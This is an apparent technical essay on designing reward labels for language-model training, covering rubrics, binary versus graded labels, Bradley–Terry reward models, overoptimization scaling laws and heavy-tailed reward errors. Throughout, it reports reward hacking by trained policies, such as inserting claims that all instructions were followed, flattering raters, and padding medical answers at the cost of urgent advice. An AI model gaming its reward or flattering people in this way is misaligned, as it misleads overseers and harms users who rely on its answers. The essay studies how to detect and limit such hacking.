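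Slow learning can't explain Chen and colleagues' main result. The yes/no policy made fewer factual errors than the policy trained on the share of supported claims, and it kept more of its general quality. It did train for longer, about 2,000 steps against 1,000, because the team stopped the graded run early to limit the damage to other abilities. But longer training normally gives a policy more opportunity to hack its reward. The delay Zhang and colleagues observed is harder to interpret, because they measured when hacking began but not how much the replies had improved by then.

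Researchers could measure the effect of resolution more directly by giving the judge a known bias. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a training environment that does this for rubrics. Because they choose the bias, they can see when the reward diverges from real quality and identify when hacking starts. Researchers could test the same bias with two, five and eleven rating levels, and compare how far each policy exploits it once all of them have improved equally in real quality.

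### Many yes/no marks in one score

Rubrics combine the two kinds of reward by adding yes/no marks into a graded score. Ten equally weighted marks give a score with 11 levels, and ten marks with different weights can give up to 1,024. Engineers can also turn the marks into a two-level reward by giving 1 only if the answer meets every criterion. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) calls these two methods the constraint satisfaction rate and all-or-nothing, and notes that both cause difficulties when used as rewards.

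*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares yes/no rewards with graded rewards for training Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. The table gives the percentage of test answers that met every criterion.

| Reward | Complex requests | Instructions from earlier in a conversation | Standing instructions | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
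| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Share of criteria met | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |
| Half of each | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |

The all-or-nothing reward had the best average, but the graded one scored 8 points higher on instructions from earlier in a conversation. The last row also contains an error. The mixed reward's three scores average 52.8, not 55.7, so it may have ranked last instead of second.

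The test was all-or-nothing, which favored the all-or-nothing reward. A policy that goes from meeting 70% of the criteria to meeting 90% scores no higher on this test unless more of its answers meet every criterion. The result is therefore better evidence for training on the measure one cares about than for yes/no rewards being safer. He and colleagues also suggest that the graded reward passes on more of the judge's mistakes about individual criteria.

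All-or-nothing scoring did not prevent reward hacking. In early experiments, the policy added remarks such as "all instructions are followed", which could mislead the judge. The team trained a better judge and added two criteria to every rubric, one against odd additions such as long self-evaluations and one against answers that break off in the last sentence. When they removed these criteria, the hacking returned.

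### Cheap points and missed decisions

Adding up marks, unlike giving a single verdict, lets a policy make up for failing an important criterion by meeting several easy ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* examined this in medical advice. *Coverage* is the score on detailed criteria for each case, the kind that training rewarded. *Appropriateness* is the score on criteria that physicians wrote and the team kept out of training, such as whether the answer clearly tells someone to seek emergency care.

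Training on a weighted sum of yes/no marks raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Given only the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained policy wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. A version with answers 42% shorter scored only 27.1 for appropriateness, so length was not the underlying cause.

The team also edited the untrained model's answers to see how different changes affected the score. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Paraphrasing alone moved the score by about 1 point, so the drop from deleting the key advice was no larger than the judge's ordinary variation.

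Grouping the criteria changes these incentives. Suppose one criterion requires the right decision about urgency, which the policy makes 20% of the time, and three others each require a simple reminder, which it includes 50% of the time, all independently. If the four criteria are marked separately and count equally, the expected reward is 0.43, and always including the reminders raises it to 0.80 without any better decisions. If the answer must meet all four criteria to get any reward, the expected reward starts at 0.025 and the reminders raise it only to 0.20, so the policy has to make better decisions to raise it further.

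The researchers tried several ways of combining the criteria. The figures are averages over three training runs.

| How the criteria became a reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of separate yes/no marks | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| All-or-nothing groups, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Rewritten groups, yes/no for each group | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Rewritten groups, four levels for each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
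| A single all-or-nothing group | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |

The two rows with rewritten groups differ almost only in resolution. Giving each group four levels instead of two changed appropriateness by 0.5 points, well within the variation between runs, and left coverage almost the same. Both versions did far better than the sum of separate marks. In this experiment, the damage came from letting minor criteria compensate for major ones, and a graded judgment of each group avoided it as well as a yes/no judgment did. Verma similarly recommends making the other components of a reward depend on correctness once a policy starts to hack them.

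The single all-or-nothing group also shows the drawback of ties. In about two-thirds of the sets of sampled answers, every answer received the same reward. Coverage improved less than with several rewritten groups, though appropriateness was just as good.

None of these rewards brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's level. The rewritten groups were still added into a total, so extra material still raised the reward. Summing separate marks lowered appropriateness in medicine, science and general dialogue, but raised it by 16 points in writing.

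### Wrong marks and missing criteria

A yes/no mark can also be wrong. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong judge model, and had three leading models check the judge's marks. Every 25 steps, the team looked at the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. In medicine, the three checkers unanimously rejected 39% of the weak judge's new marks at first and 65% later. They rejected between 15% and 21% of the strong judge's new marks throughout.

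The most common error, about a third of the total, was accepting an answer that had only one of two required elements. All-or-nothing groups could make this error more harmful, because the judge must confirm several things in one verdict. Grouping prevents easy points from making up for missed hard ones only if the judge notices the missing part.

A better judge solved only part of the problem. After training with the strong judge in medicine, leading models preferred the trained policy to the original on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

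Mahmoud and colleagues trace this partly to what the rubrics rewarded. About 90% of the weight went to criteria that an answer meets by containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Less than 9% went to checking that claims were true or that unwanted material was absent. During training, the share of criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. The team did not test whether changing the weights would help. More levels for each criterion would let a judge distinguish a thorough mention from a passing one, but would not penalize a false claim that no criterion covers.

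## How labels become rewards, and how high the rewards can go

In training on human feedback, the policy usually receives a reward model's score rather than the label itself. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) still uses such a model as the main reward for open-ended tasks, where no program can check the answer. A score fitted to comparisons has no natural maximum, even if every label was a binary choice.

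### Comparisons have no top score

Under the Bradley–Terry rule, the gap between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that one answer beats the other:

$$r(x,A) - r(x,B) = \ln \frac{P(A \succ B)}{1 - P(A \succ B)}$$

Suppose answers with a feature such as a warm compliment win 99% of their comparisons with plain answers. The best-fitting reward gap is then ln 99, or about 4.6 points. At 99.9% it is 6.9, and at 99.99% it is 9.2. Each tenfold drop in the share of losses adds about 2.3 points, and if the feature never loses, no finite gap is large enough.

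When a reward model is trained by regression on 1–5 ratings, its targets can't exceed 5. If raters give answers with a given feature a 5 in 99% of cases and a 4 otherwise, the average target for those answers is 4.99. If they give a 5 in 99.9% of cases, the average is 4.999.

The earlier model, in which flattery adds to a rater's impression, shows how the two rules differ. The table assumes there are enough labels to fit the scores exactly.

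| Flattery added to the impression | Gain in average rating | Win rate against a plain answer | Gain in Bradley–Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 76.0% | 1.15 |
| 2 | 1.62 | 92.1% | 2.46 |
| 4 | 1.99 | 99.8% | 6.06 |

Going from 2 to 4 adds less than 0.4 points to the rating but 3.6 to the Bradley–Terry score. Near the top of the rating scale, a policy trained on ratings would get little extra reward for flattering more heavily or for turning a very good answer into a superb one, because the ceiling limits the reward for both.

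Adding rating levels does not by itself restore the ceiling on rewards, because the fitting rule determines whether near-unanimous agreement about a small advantage becomes a large reward. Suppose 99% of raters call one answer "slightly better" than another and 1% call it "slightly worse". Weighting the Bradley–Terry loss by strength of preference still gives a reward gap of 4.6 between the answers, because both labels are equally strong and get the same weight. Squared error, with the labels coded as +1 and −1, gives a gap of 0.98.

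Real reward models seldom have enough data to measure a 99.9% win rate. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts them with a public chatbot leaderboard, which fits scores for 130 models to more than 1.7 million comparisons. In reward modeling, raters typically compare each answer only once, so the model has to infer an answer's score from features it shares with other answers. Small errors in the predicted win rate matter most at the extremes. Predicting 50.9% instead of 50% changes the score gap between two answers by 0.04 points, while predicting 99.9% instead of 99% changes it by 2.3. The paper therefore suggests comparing answers of fairly similar quality.

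Training can also treat a single label per pair as certainty. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) explains that when a pair's only label favors one response, the observed preference rate is 100%, which only an infinite reward gap can match. A policy trained directly on such comparisons then overfits, however strong the penalty for moving away from the original model. Training normally stops long before any gap becomes infinite, but *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes predicted probabilities drifting toward 1 as a common failure and adds a loss term to limit the gaps.

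Rating models can also predict rewards above the highest rating in their training data. Suppose ratings rise steadily with length, from 3 for the shortest answers to 5 at 400 words. A model that fit a straight line to these ratings would predict 8 for a 1,000-word answer. To cap the reward, an engineer has to limit the model's predictions as well as the labels.

### True quality rises, then falls

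*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic study of what happens when a policy is optimized too hard against a fitted reward. Human labels would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the raters. It always chose the answer it scored higher. The team fitted smaller reward models to these choices, optimized against them, and used the gold score as the measure of true quality.

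They optimized in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by *best-of-n*, which samples $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest fitted score. To measure how far each method moved the policy $\pi$ from the original model $\pi_0$, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

It is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the policy favors answers that the original model rarely gave. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$, two simple curves described the gain in true quality:

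$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here $\alpha$ controls the early gain and $\beta$ the later loss. For example, if $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, best-of-n improves quality by at most 1.25. It reaches this maximum at $d = 2.5$, which means choosing among about 1,400 answers. At $d = 5$ the gain has disappeared, although the fitted reward is still rising.

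Larger reward models and more data reduced the decline, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A KL penalty acted much like stopping training early.

As with the Pong player, the policy over-optimized even though the labels were binary and free of error. But Gao and colleagues didn't try labels with more levels or labels with the mistakes that people make.

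Four years later, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimization a given amount of data can support. In their mathematical model, the gain in true quality is at most

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality among answers, $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If $p = 1$, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit set by the data from 4.2σ to 5.2σ. A hundred times as many labels thus buys about 24% more improvement. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting $K$ grow only as fast as $\ln(pM)$, because going further risks optimizing the reward model's errors.

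They tested the predicted growth with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak in true quality closely followed the square root of $\ln M$, even when random noise reversed a third of the labels. But for the smallest reward models, a plain logarithm fitted about as well.

The proof's data limit depends only on how many answers appear in the comparisons, so it would be the same if each label gave an exact score. For large datasets with $p = 1$, binary comparisons can come within a factor of about 1.4 of that limit, so finer labels can't raise the peak by much more than that in this model. The model assumes that the quality of one answer gives no information about the quality of another.

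### Rare errors with enormous scores

A KL penalty subtracts a multiple of the divergence from the reward, which should make it costly to seek out strange answers that the reward model overrates. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that this protection depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare. They write the fitted reward as

$$U = V + X$$

where $V$ is the true value of an answer and $X$ is the error. The error has a *heavy tail* if the probability of exceeding a threshold falls more slowly than any exponential function as the threshold rises. Formally, for every $s > 0$,

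$$\lim_{t \to \infty} e^{st}\, P(X > t) = \infty$$

Suppose the policy raises the probability of answers with errors above $t$ to $10/t$. This adds at least about 10 points to the average reward for any $t$. The next table compares the KL divergence this requires for a heavy tail, where the original model's errors exceed $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, and a light tail, where the probability is $e^{-t}$.

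| Error threshold $t$ | Share of answers above it after training | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.0 |
| 10 million | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can gain the same 10 points with almost no penalty by producing ever rarer and more extreme answers, and strengthening the penalty doesn't prevent this. Nearly all the other answers stay the same, so true quality hardly improves. The theorem proves that such policies exist, but training may never find them, because the original model would exceed even the first threshold only once in a billion answers.

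The light-tailed case is more encouraging if the error $X$ is independent of true value $V$. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty then raises true value without limit, provided true value has no upper limit. If $V$ and $X$ are also normally distributed with equal variance, for example, half of each extra point of reward is real improvement.

Independence is a strict condition. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true value is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for answers whose true value is within one point of the average, and is zero for all others. The highest scores then go mostly to mediocre answers with large errors, so selecting for high scores brings the average true value back to zero. This happens even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality.

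*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) had also traced the danger to the tail of the error distribution, and distinguished optimization that becomes useless from optimization that does harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) then dropped the assumption that quality and error are independent. When both are normally distributed and quality varies more, optimizing the measure still improves quality, even if quality and error are correlated. In the paper's heavy-tailed example, the largest errors tend to occur in the worst answers, and optimization drives quality to its minimum.

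Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. The team then searched for unusual text with a very high score. If a model produced the best text from this search 1% of the time, its average reward would rise by only about 0.02 points, and its KL divergence from the original model would be 13. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed, though a stronger search might find worse errors. So a Bradley–Terry score can have no ceiling and still have a light tail. Kwa and colleagues attribute the decline that Gao and colleagues measured to dependence between error and quality.

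Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that some recent projects have dropped the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards. In place of the KL penalty, they penalize steep peaks in the reward, reasoning that a small change to an answer should rarely change its quality much. In one experiment with a judge model and math problems, steepness increased just as the policy began to hack the reward, and penalizing it kept true performance from collapsing.

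### What a bounded reward rules out

A reward with a maximum can't have a heavy upper tail. On a 1–5 scale, changing 1% of the answers can raise the average rating by at most 0.04 points, so a few highly rated answers among thousands of ordinary ones barely change the average. Kwa and colleagues therefore list a bounded reward as one way to prevent the catastrophic case.

A cap on the reward doesn't prevent the policy from exploiting a modest scoring error on every answer. If flattery raises an average answer's rating from 3 to 5, a policy that always flatters gains two points, the most it could have gained by improving its answers. The policy that praised its own answers as complete and correct did something similar under a rubric whose total could not exceed 1.

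The bound also has to apply to each answer's reward. Kwa and colleagues consider an objective that bounds the policy's average reward instead. With heavy-tailed errors, a few extreme answers could bring that average close to its useful maximum, and the KL penalty would then pull the remaining answers back toward the original model.

A bound can misrepresent the goal. The same paper gives the example of a stock-trading agent that would ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one if engineers clipped its rewards. Similarly, someone rating an AI assistant on a 1–5 scale might give a useless answer and a dangerous one the same lowest score.

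### Reward models fitted to ratings

For these reasons, reward models trained on ratings may resist over-optimization better, but there is little direct evidence. In the NVIDIA experiments, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues compared regression with Bradley–Terry only on fixed answers. A later dataset in the same series, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), comes with reward models trained with the strength-weighted Bradley–Terry loss, which puts no upper limit on the reward.

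In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested reward models under optimization. They fitted one model to comparisons and another to human ratings of several attributes, such as helpfulness and verbosity. They then optimized against different combinations of the two, on prompts unlike those in the reward models' training data, and measured true quality with a larger reward model.

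Averaging the two models' scores made true quality rise steadily during reinforcement learning. But with best-of-n, the average did worse than the comparison model alone, because the rating model had less data and was less accurate. Training one shared network on both kinds of label worked best with both methods.

The shared network performed about as well when the policy received only its comparison score. That reward was still an unbounded Bradley–Terry score, so the ratings must have helped mainly by improving what the network learned. The experiment also can't separate the effect of extra levels from that of extra information. Raters who score correctness and verbosity separately provide information that a single overall rating would not, however many levels it had.

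Engineers can also keep binary comparisons and change the rule for fitting them. Sun and colleagues propose a classifier that predicts, from one answer at a time, whether that answer won its comparison. A longer version of their work, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), reports that classifiers generally outperformed Bradley–Terry models on two further datasets. A classifier's underlying score can also grow without limit, so this result doesn't show that a ceiling helps.

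### Squashing and clipping

Engineers can impose a ceiling after fitting the reward model. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) passes the difference between an answer's score and that of a reference answer through the function $\sigma$ from the Bradley–Terry rule:

$$r_{\text{squashed}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

The result is the predicted probability that the answer would beat the reference. The method averages this probability over several reference answers to make the reward more stable.

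Suppose an honest improvement raises one answer from level with the reference to 1 point above it, while heavier flattery raises another from 4.6 to 6.9 points above it. Without squashing, the flattery adds more than twice as much reward as the honest improvement.

| Change in score relative to the reference | Extra reward, unchanged | Extra reward, squashed | Extra reward, clipped at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
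| 0 to 1 | 1.0 | 0.23 | 1.0 |
| 4.6 to 6.9 | 2.3 | 0.009 | 0 |

*Clipping* replaces every score above a limit with the limit. This completely removes the incentive for heavier flattery, but it also removes any incentive to improve an answer beyond the limit. Both methods still reward the first dose of flattery, which raises an answer's score from 0 to 4.6.

Squashing rewards does not protect against exploitation by best-of-n. Best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards, which squashing preserves, so it selects the same answer. Squashing can help in reinforcement learning because that also depends on the size of the differences between rewards.

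### Dividing by the spread

GRPO can undo the squashing because it divides each answer's difference from the group average by the spread of the group's scores. Suppose six of eight answers score 4.6 points above the reference and two flattering ones score 6.9. Squashing turns the scores into 0.990 and 0.999, but the division turns them into −0.6 and +1.7, exactly what the original scores would have given. Squashing still limits the advantage of the highest score if the group also contains weaker answers. With four answers at 0, 1, 4.6 and 6.9, the top two are 0.83 apart after the division without squashing and only 0.04 apart with it.

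*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, the division discards everything except which answer scored higher. The higher-scoring answer gets +1 and the other −1, whether their scores differ by 0.01 or by 10. A policy trained this way on ratings from 0 to 100 in effect receives binary comparisons.

The reverse happens to yes/no rewards in larger groups. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) shows that if a share $p$ of the answers pass, each pass becomes $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each failure $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. A pass is worth +3 when only 10% of answers pass and +0.33 when 90% do. A two-level reward can therefore take many values by the time it reaches the policy, and a mistaken "yes" does the most damage on prompts where the policy usually fails.

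Dividing each prompt's scores by their standard deviation also gives noise more influence. Suppose the reward model's random error has a standard deviation of 0.2 on every prompt. If true quality has a standard deviation of 1 on one prompt and 0.05 on another, noise accounts for about 4% of the variance in scores on the first and 94% on the second. The division gives both prompts equal weight, although the second prompt's scores vary only a fifth as much and would otherwise have correspondingly less effect on training.

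*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested this with a Bradley–Terry-style reward. Leaving out the division improved the quality and variety of the policy's answers, but made little difference for sparse rewards without noise. Wang, Li and colleagues blame the division for the dark images in their experiment, and argue that clipping the values afterward wouldn't solve the problem. Clipping would make each update smaller, but the policy would still move toward whatever the reward model overrates.

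## What binary labels leave out

Flattery can raise a label without improving the answer. A label can also stay the same when the answer gets worse, so a policy can decline in quality without losing reward. This happens more easily when labels have few levels. An answer that slips from excellent to barely acceptable still gets a thumbs up. In a comparison, a win counts the same whether the worse answer has a typo or recommends a lethal dose.

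### A medical error against better style

Whitfill and Slocum illustrate the problem with two models that answer the same three prompts. On the first, Model A avoids a dangerous medical error that Model B makes, which is worth 100 units. On each of the other two, Model B has slightly better spelling and style, which is worth 0.2 units. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, although Model A is better by 99.6 units overall.

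Fitting a Bradley–Terry model doesn't solve this. If 99% of raters agree on each prompt, every win counts as a gap of 4.6 points, so Model B is still 4.6 points ahead. Bradley–Terry estimates the size of an improvement from how often raters prefer it, but that frequency partly reflects how obvious the improvement is, and a spelling mistake can be as obvious as a medical one.

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only comparisons can always find the best available model, however many comparisons it uses. The proof needs only two models, two prompts and two developers. Each model gives the better answer to a different prompt. The developers agree on which answer is better for each prompt, so their comparisons are identical, but one cares more about the first prompt and the other cares more about the second. Any method that uses only comparisons must therefore pick the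 same model for both developers, and that model is the wrong one for one of them.

The theorem matters only if a model has to give up quality on one prompt to gain it on another. If one available model had the best answer to every prompt, comparisons would be enough to find it. Whitfill and Slocum tested whether real training involves such trade-offs by tracking the loss on 100 held-out examples while training a policy on comparisons. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

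Adding a few levels recovers only some of this missing information. "Much better" could describe the correction of a wrong date or of a wrong dose, so two developers with different priorities could still produce identical graded labels. Ratings from 1 to 5 have a similar problem, because the step from 4 to 5 may not be worth as much as the step from 1 to 2.

### Putting a price on an improvement

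Whitfill and Slocum propose asking raters the most they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. A five-dollar difference between answers is worth five times as much as a one-dollar difference, and a rater can use the same unit for medicine and spelling. Dividing each rater's amounts by their standard deviation corrects for raters who name larger sums in general. If the amounts are accurate and cover every prompt and answer, and an extra dollar is always worth the same to a rater, a reward fitted to the amounts identifies the best available model.

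Five raters, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, provided more than 25,000 judgments on conversations from Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF. They reported that naming an amount took roughly 6–10% longer than choosing an answer. One rater preferred a proper list of common data structures by 6.34 over an answer that was only a spreadsheet error message. A slightly more formal and informative definition of "nuclear family" was worth only 0.13. On a small separate set of examples, raters agreed about 67% of the time.

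A model trained on the amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained only on which answer won. Whitfill and Slocum take this as evidence that the amounts contain information that comparisons lack. But only the first model had seen any amounts, and learning their typical size would reduce its error even if the differences between them were mostly noise.

Their three training experiments are more informative. In the first, raters judged pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so they could also say which model they preferred as a whole. Training on amounts favored a model that the rater liked at least as much as the other in 90% of 401 cases, and training on comparisons did so in 83%. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the figures were 92% and 33%. This experiment tests the theorem's central claim directly, though raters may have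 chosen a model overall by adding up the amounts they had just given.

The second experiment used a reward model in place of people. The policy trained on exact score differences reached a 50% higher average reward than the policy trained on comparisons, and it did better after 2,000 steps than the comparison policy did after 14,000. The reward model's labels had no human error, so the result shows how much preference strength could help under ideal conditions.

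The third experiment trained a chatbot on the human amounts. The table shows how often each policy ranked the rater's preferred answer above the other one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged which pairs differed mainly in substance and which mainly in style.

| Pairs in the test | Trained on comparisons | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, equal weight | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| All pairs, weighted by amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
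| Differences in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Differences in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |

The pattern fits the theory, since training on comparisons taught style better and substance worse. However, most of the figures are close to 50%, the rate expected from guessing. The policy trained on amounts kept its advantage on the weighted test when Whitfill and Slocum changed the penalty for drifting from the original model, but that advantage ranged from 4 to 28 percentage points. On Arena-Hard, a test against GPT-4, the policy trained on amounts had a win rate of 5.9%, compared with 3.8% for the one trained on comparisons.

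### Could a policy inflate the amounts?

Whitfill and Slocum did not test this. They trained their policies on a fixed collection of answers, and did not have raters price the trained policies' own answers and then train on the results. The policies therefore had no chance to learn what makes people name larger sums.

The raters also never paid anything. Whitfill and Slocum defend this by citing *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, by Murphy, Allen and colleagues, as evidence that stated and real payments don't differ much. The paper provides weaker support than the citation suggests. In the 28 studies it covers, which measured both kinds of payment, the median ratio of stated to actual payment was 1.35, but the average was 2.60 because a few ratios were very high.

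The exaggeration also grew with the amount. According to Murphy and colleagues' estimates, people who say $10 would pay about $10, while people who say $32.50 would pay about $16. An improvement rated at $32.50 therefore looks 3.25 times as valuable as one rated at $10 but is worth only about 1.6 times as much. Dividing by each rater's standard deviation can't correct this, because it rescales all of a rater's answers by the same factor.

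Murphy and colleagues found less exaggeration when people chose between options than when they named a price. But Marketing Center's *Quick but not dirty* describes Jonas Schmidt and Tammo Bijmolt's meta-analysis of 47 papers on consumer goods, which found that asking people directly was more accurate than using indirect methods. Neither analysis covers a seller who keeps adjusting a product's description to make people name higher prices, which is closer to what a policy does in training.

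Dollar amounts have no ceiling, so a policy could gain a lot by influencing only a few raters. Suppose an improvement is worth $1 to everyone, but an alarming warning in the better answer leads one rater in 100 to write $200. The average rises to $2.99, nearly triple the true value. In a binary comparison, that rater would have only one vote. Whitfill and Slocum suggest giving raters a fixed budget in future work, so that money spent on one answer would not be available for another. An alarming answer could still take a larger share of the budget than it deserved.

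There are other ways to measure the strength of a preference. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes one in which raters move a slider between −1 and 1, which limits the strength a single judgment can record. In another, raters see two pairs of answers and choose the pair whose difference is easier to see. Each response is still a binary choice, but it contains information about strength because raters are comparing the sizes of two differences. The information a label leaves out therefore depends on the question as well as the number of levels.

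### Strategies that rarely come first

Comparisons can also work against strategies that are dependable but seldom the best. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) show this in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* by treating training as an election in which each prompt is a voter and each strategy is a candidate. They assume that a model has a limited set of strategies and can't always tell which one suits a prompt. The table adds numbers to one of their examples.

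| Strategy | Value on prompt 1 | Value on prompt 2 | Value on prompt 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

If the model can't tell these prompts apart, it has to use the same strategy for all three, and C is the best choice even though it doesn't come first on any of them. Standard RLHF in effect gives a strategy one point for each rival it beats on each prompt, which is a voting rule called the Borda count. A gets 4 points, C gets 3 and B gets 2, so training picks A, which is useless on a third of the prompts.

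No other way of using the comparisons avoids the problem in general. Zhao and colleagues prove that for any starting model and any training method, there is some goal on which the trained model falls short of the best achievable model by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. With a hundred times as many strategies, this lower bound is ten times as large. The theorem holds even with unlimited, error-free comparisons collected throughout training. But it describes the worst case, so it doesn't show that losses are this large for ordinary goals.

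Rater error could provide some of the missing information. If raters pick a slightly better answer 52% of the time and a much better one 95% of the time, repeated comparisons reveal the size of each difference. The Bradley–Terry model relies on this pattern. Zhao and colleagues reply that engineers don't know how errors relate to the strength of a preference. They also prove that if the probability of choosing an answer is instead proportional to its value, the loss can be even larger, growing in proportion to the number of strategies.

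In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask whether training on comparisons satisfies users on average when their preferences differ. They point out that many repeated comparisons from one user would reveal how strongly that user feels, but that it is much less clear what can be learned about strength of preference when the comparisons come from a mixture of users. They found that the resulting loss in average satisfaction could grow exponentially as users' choices followed their preferences more consistently.

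*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, traces this exponential growth to a mismatch between the answers people compared and the answers the starting model tends to give. If the two match and engineers clip the reward, the loss grows only in proportion to how consistent users' choices are, which is about the best any method can do. This makes disagreement between users less worrying, but it doesn't address the result from Zhao and colleagues, which holds even when everyone agrees.

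Zhao and colleagues suggest that careful reasoning is the same kind of strategy as C. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 often backtracks to recheck its work, and in their tests the vast majority of this backtracking served no purpose. They then paired two correct answers to each of 50 math and reasoning questions, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human rater, preferred the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of pairs.

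Using only correct answers left out the problems where backtracking would have prevented a mistake. But backtracking could lose most comparisons even with those problems included. Suppose a direct strategy solves 80 of 100 problems, and backtracking solves those 80 and 10 more. If raters prefer the direct answer whenever both are right and split evenly when both are wrong, backtracking wins only 15 of the 100 comparisons.

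Zhao and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is to have raters declare a tie unless one answer is significantly better. In the table, A and C would then tie on the first two prompts and C would win the third. This works only where small differences don't matter much. The second is to add a few numeric judgments, such as the size of a particular preference or a flag on an especially bad answer. The number of these judgments needed to keep the loss within a constant factor grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. Engineers could therefore use mostly comparisons and still get much of the benefit of numeric feedback.

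### What graded comparisons add

Liu and colleagues measured the benefit of extra levels by training two small reward models on the same comparisons with different label scales. The table shows their accuracy on RewardBench, whose questions differed from the training data. For the last row, the labels were the exact probability that one answer was better.

| Label for each comparison | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
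|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Adding a tie option produced most of the improvement, and going from three levels to five helped little or not at all. Liu and colleagues explain that making raters choose between answers they find equally good adds needless noise to the data. All the label scales reached 93–94% on questions similar to the training data, so finer labels mainly helped the models handle unfamiliar material.

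Human labels are less consistent than these simulated ones. To narrow the gap, Liu and colleagues suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the answer. Raters may not be able to estimate such percentages well, and a flattering answer might raise their estimates.

Graded labels from people also seem to help. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained a reward model on the seven-level comparisons in HelpSteer2. Their method learns the score gap that corresponds to each level, instead of having engineers set the gaps by hand. The model made 282 errors on RewardBench, compared with 433 for plain Bradley–Terry.

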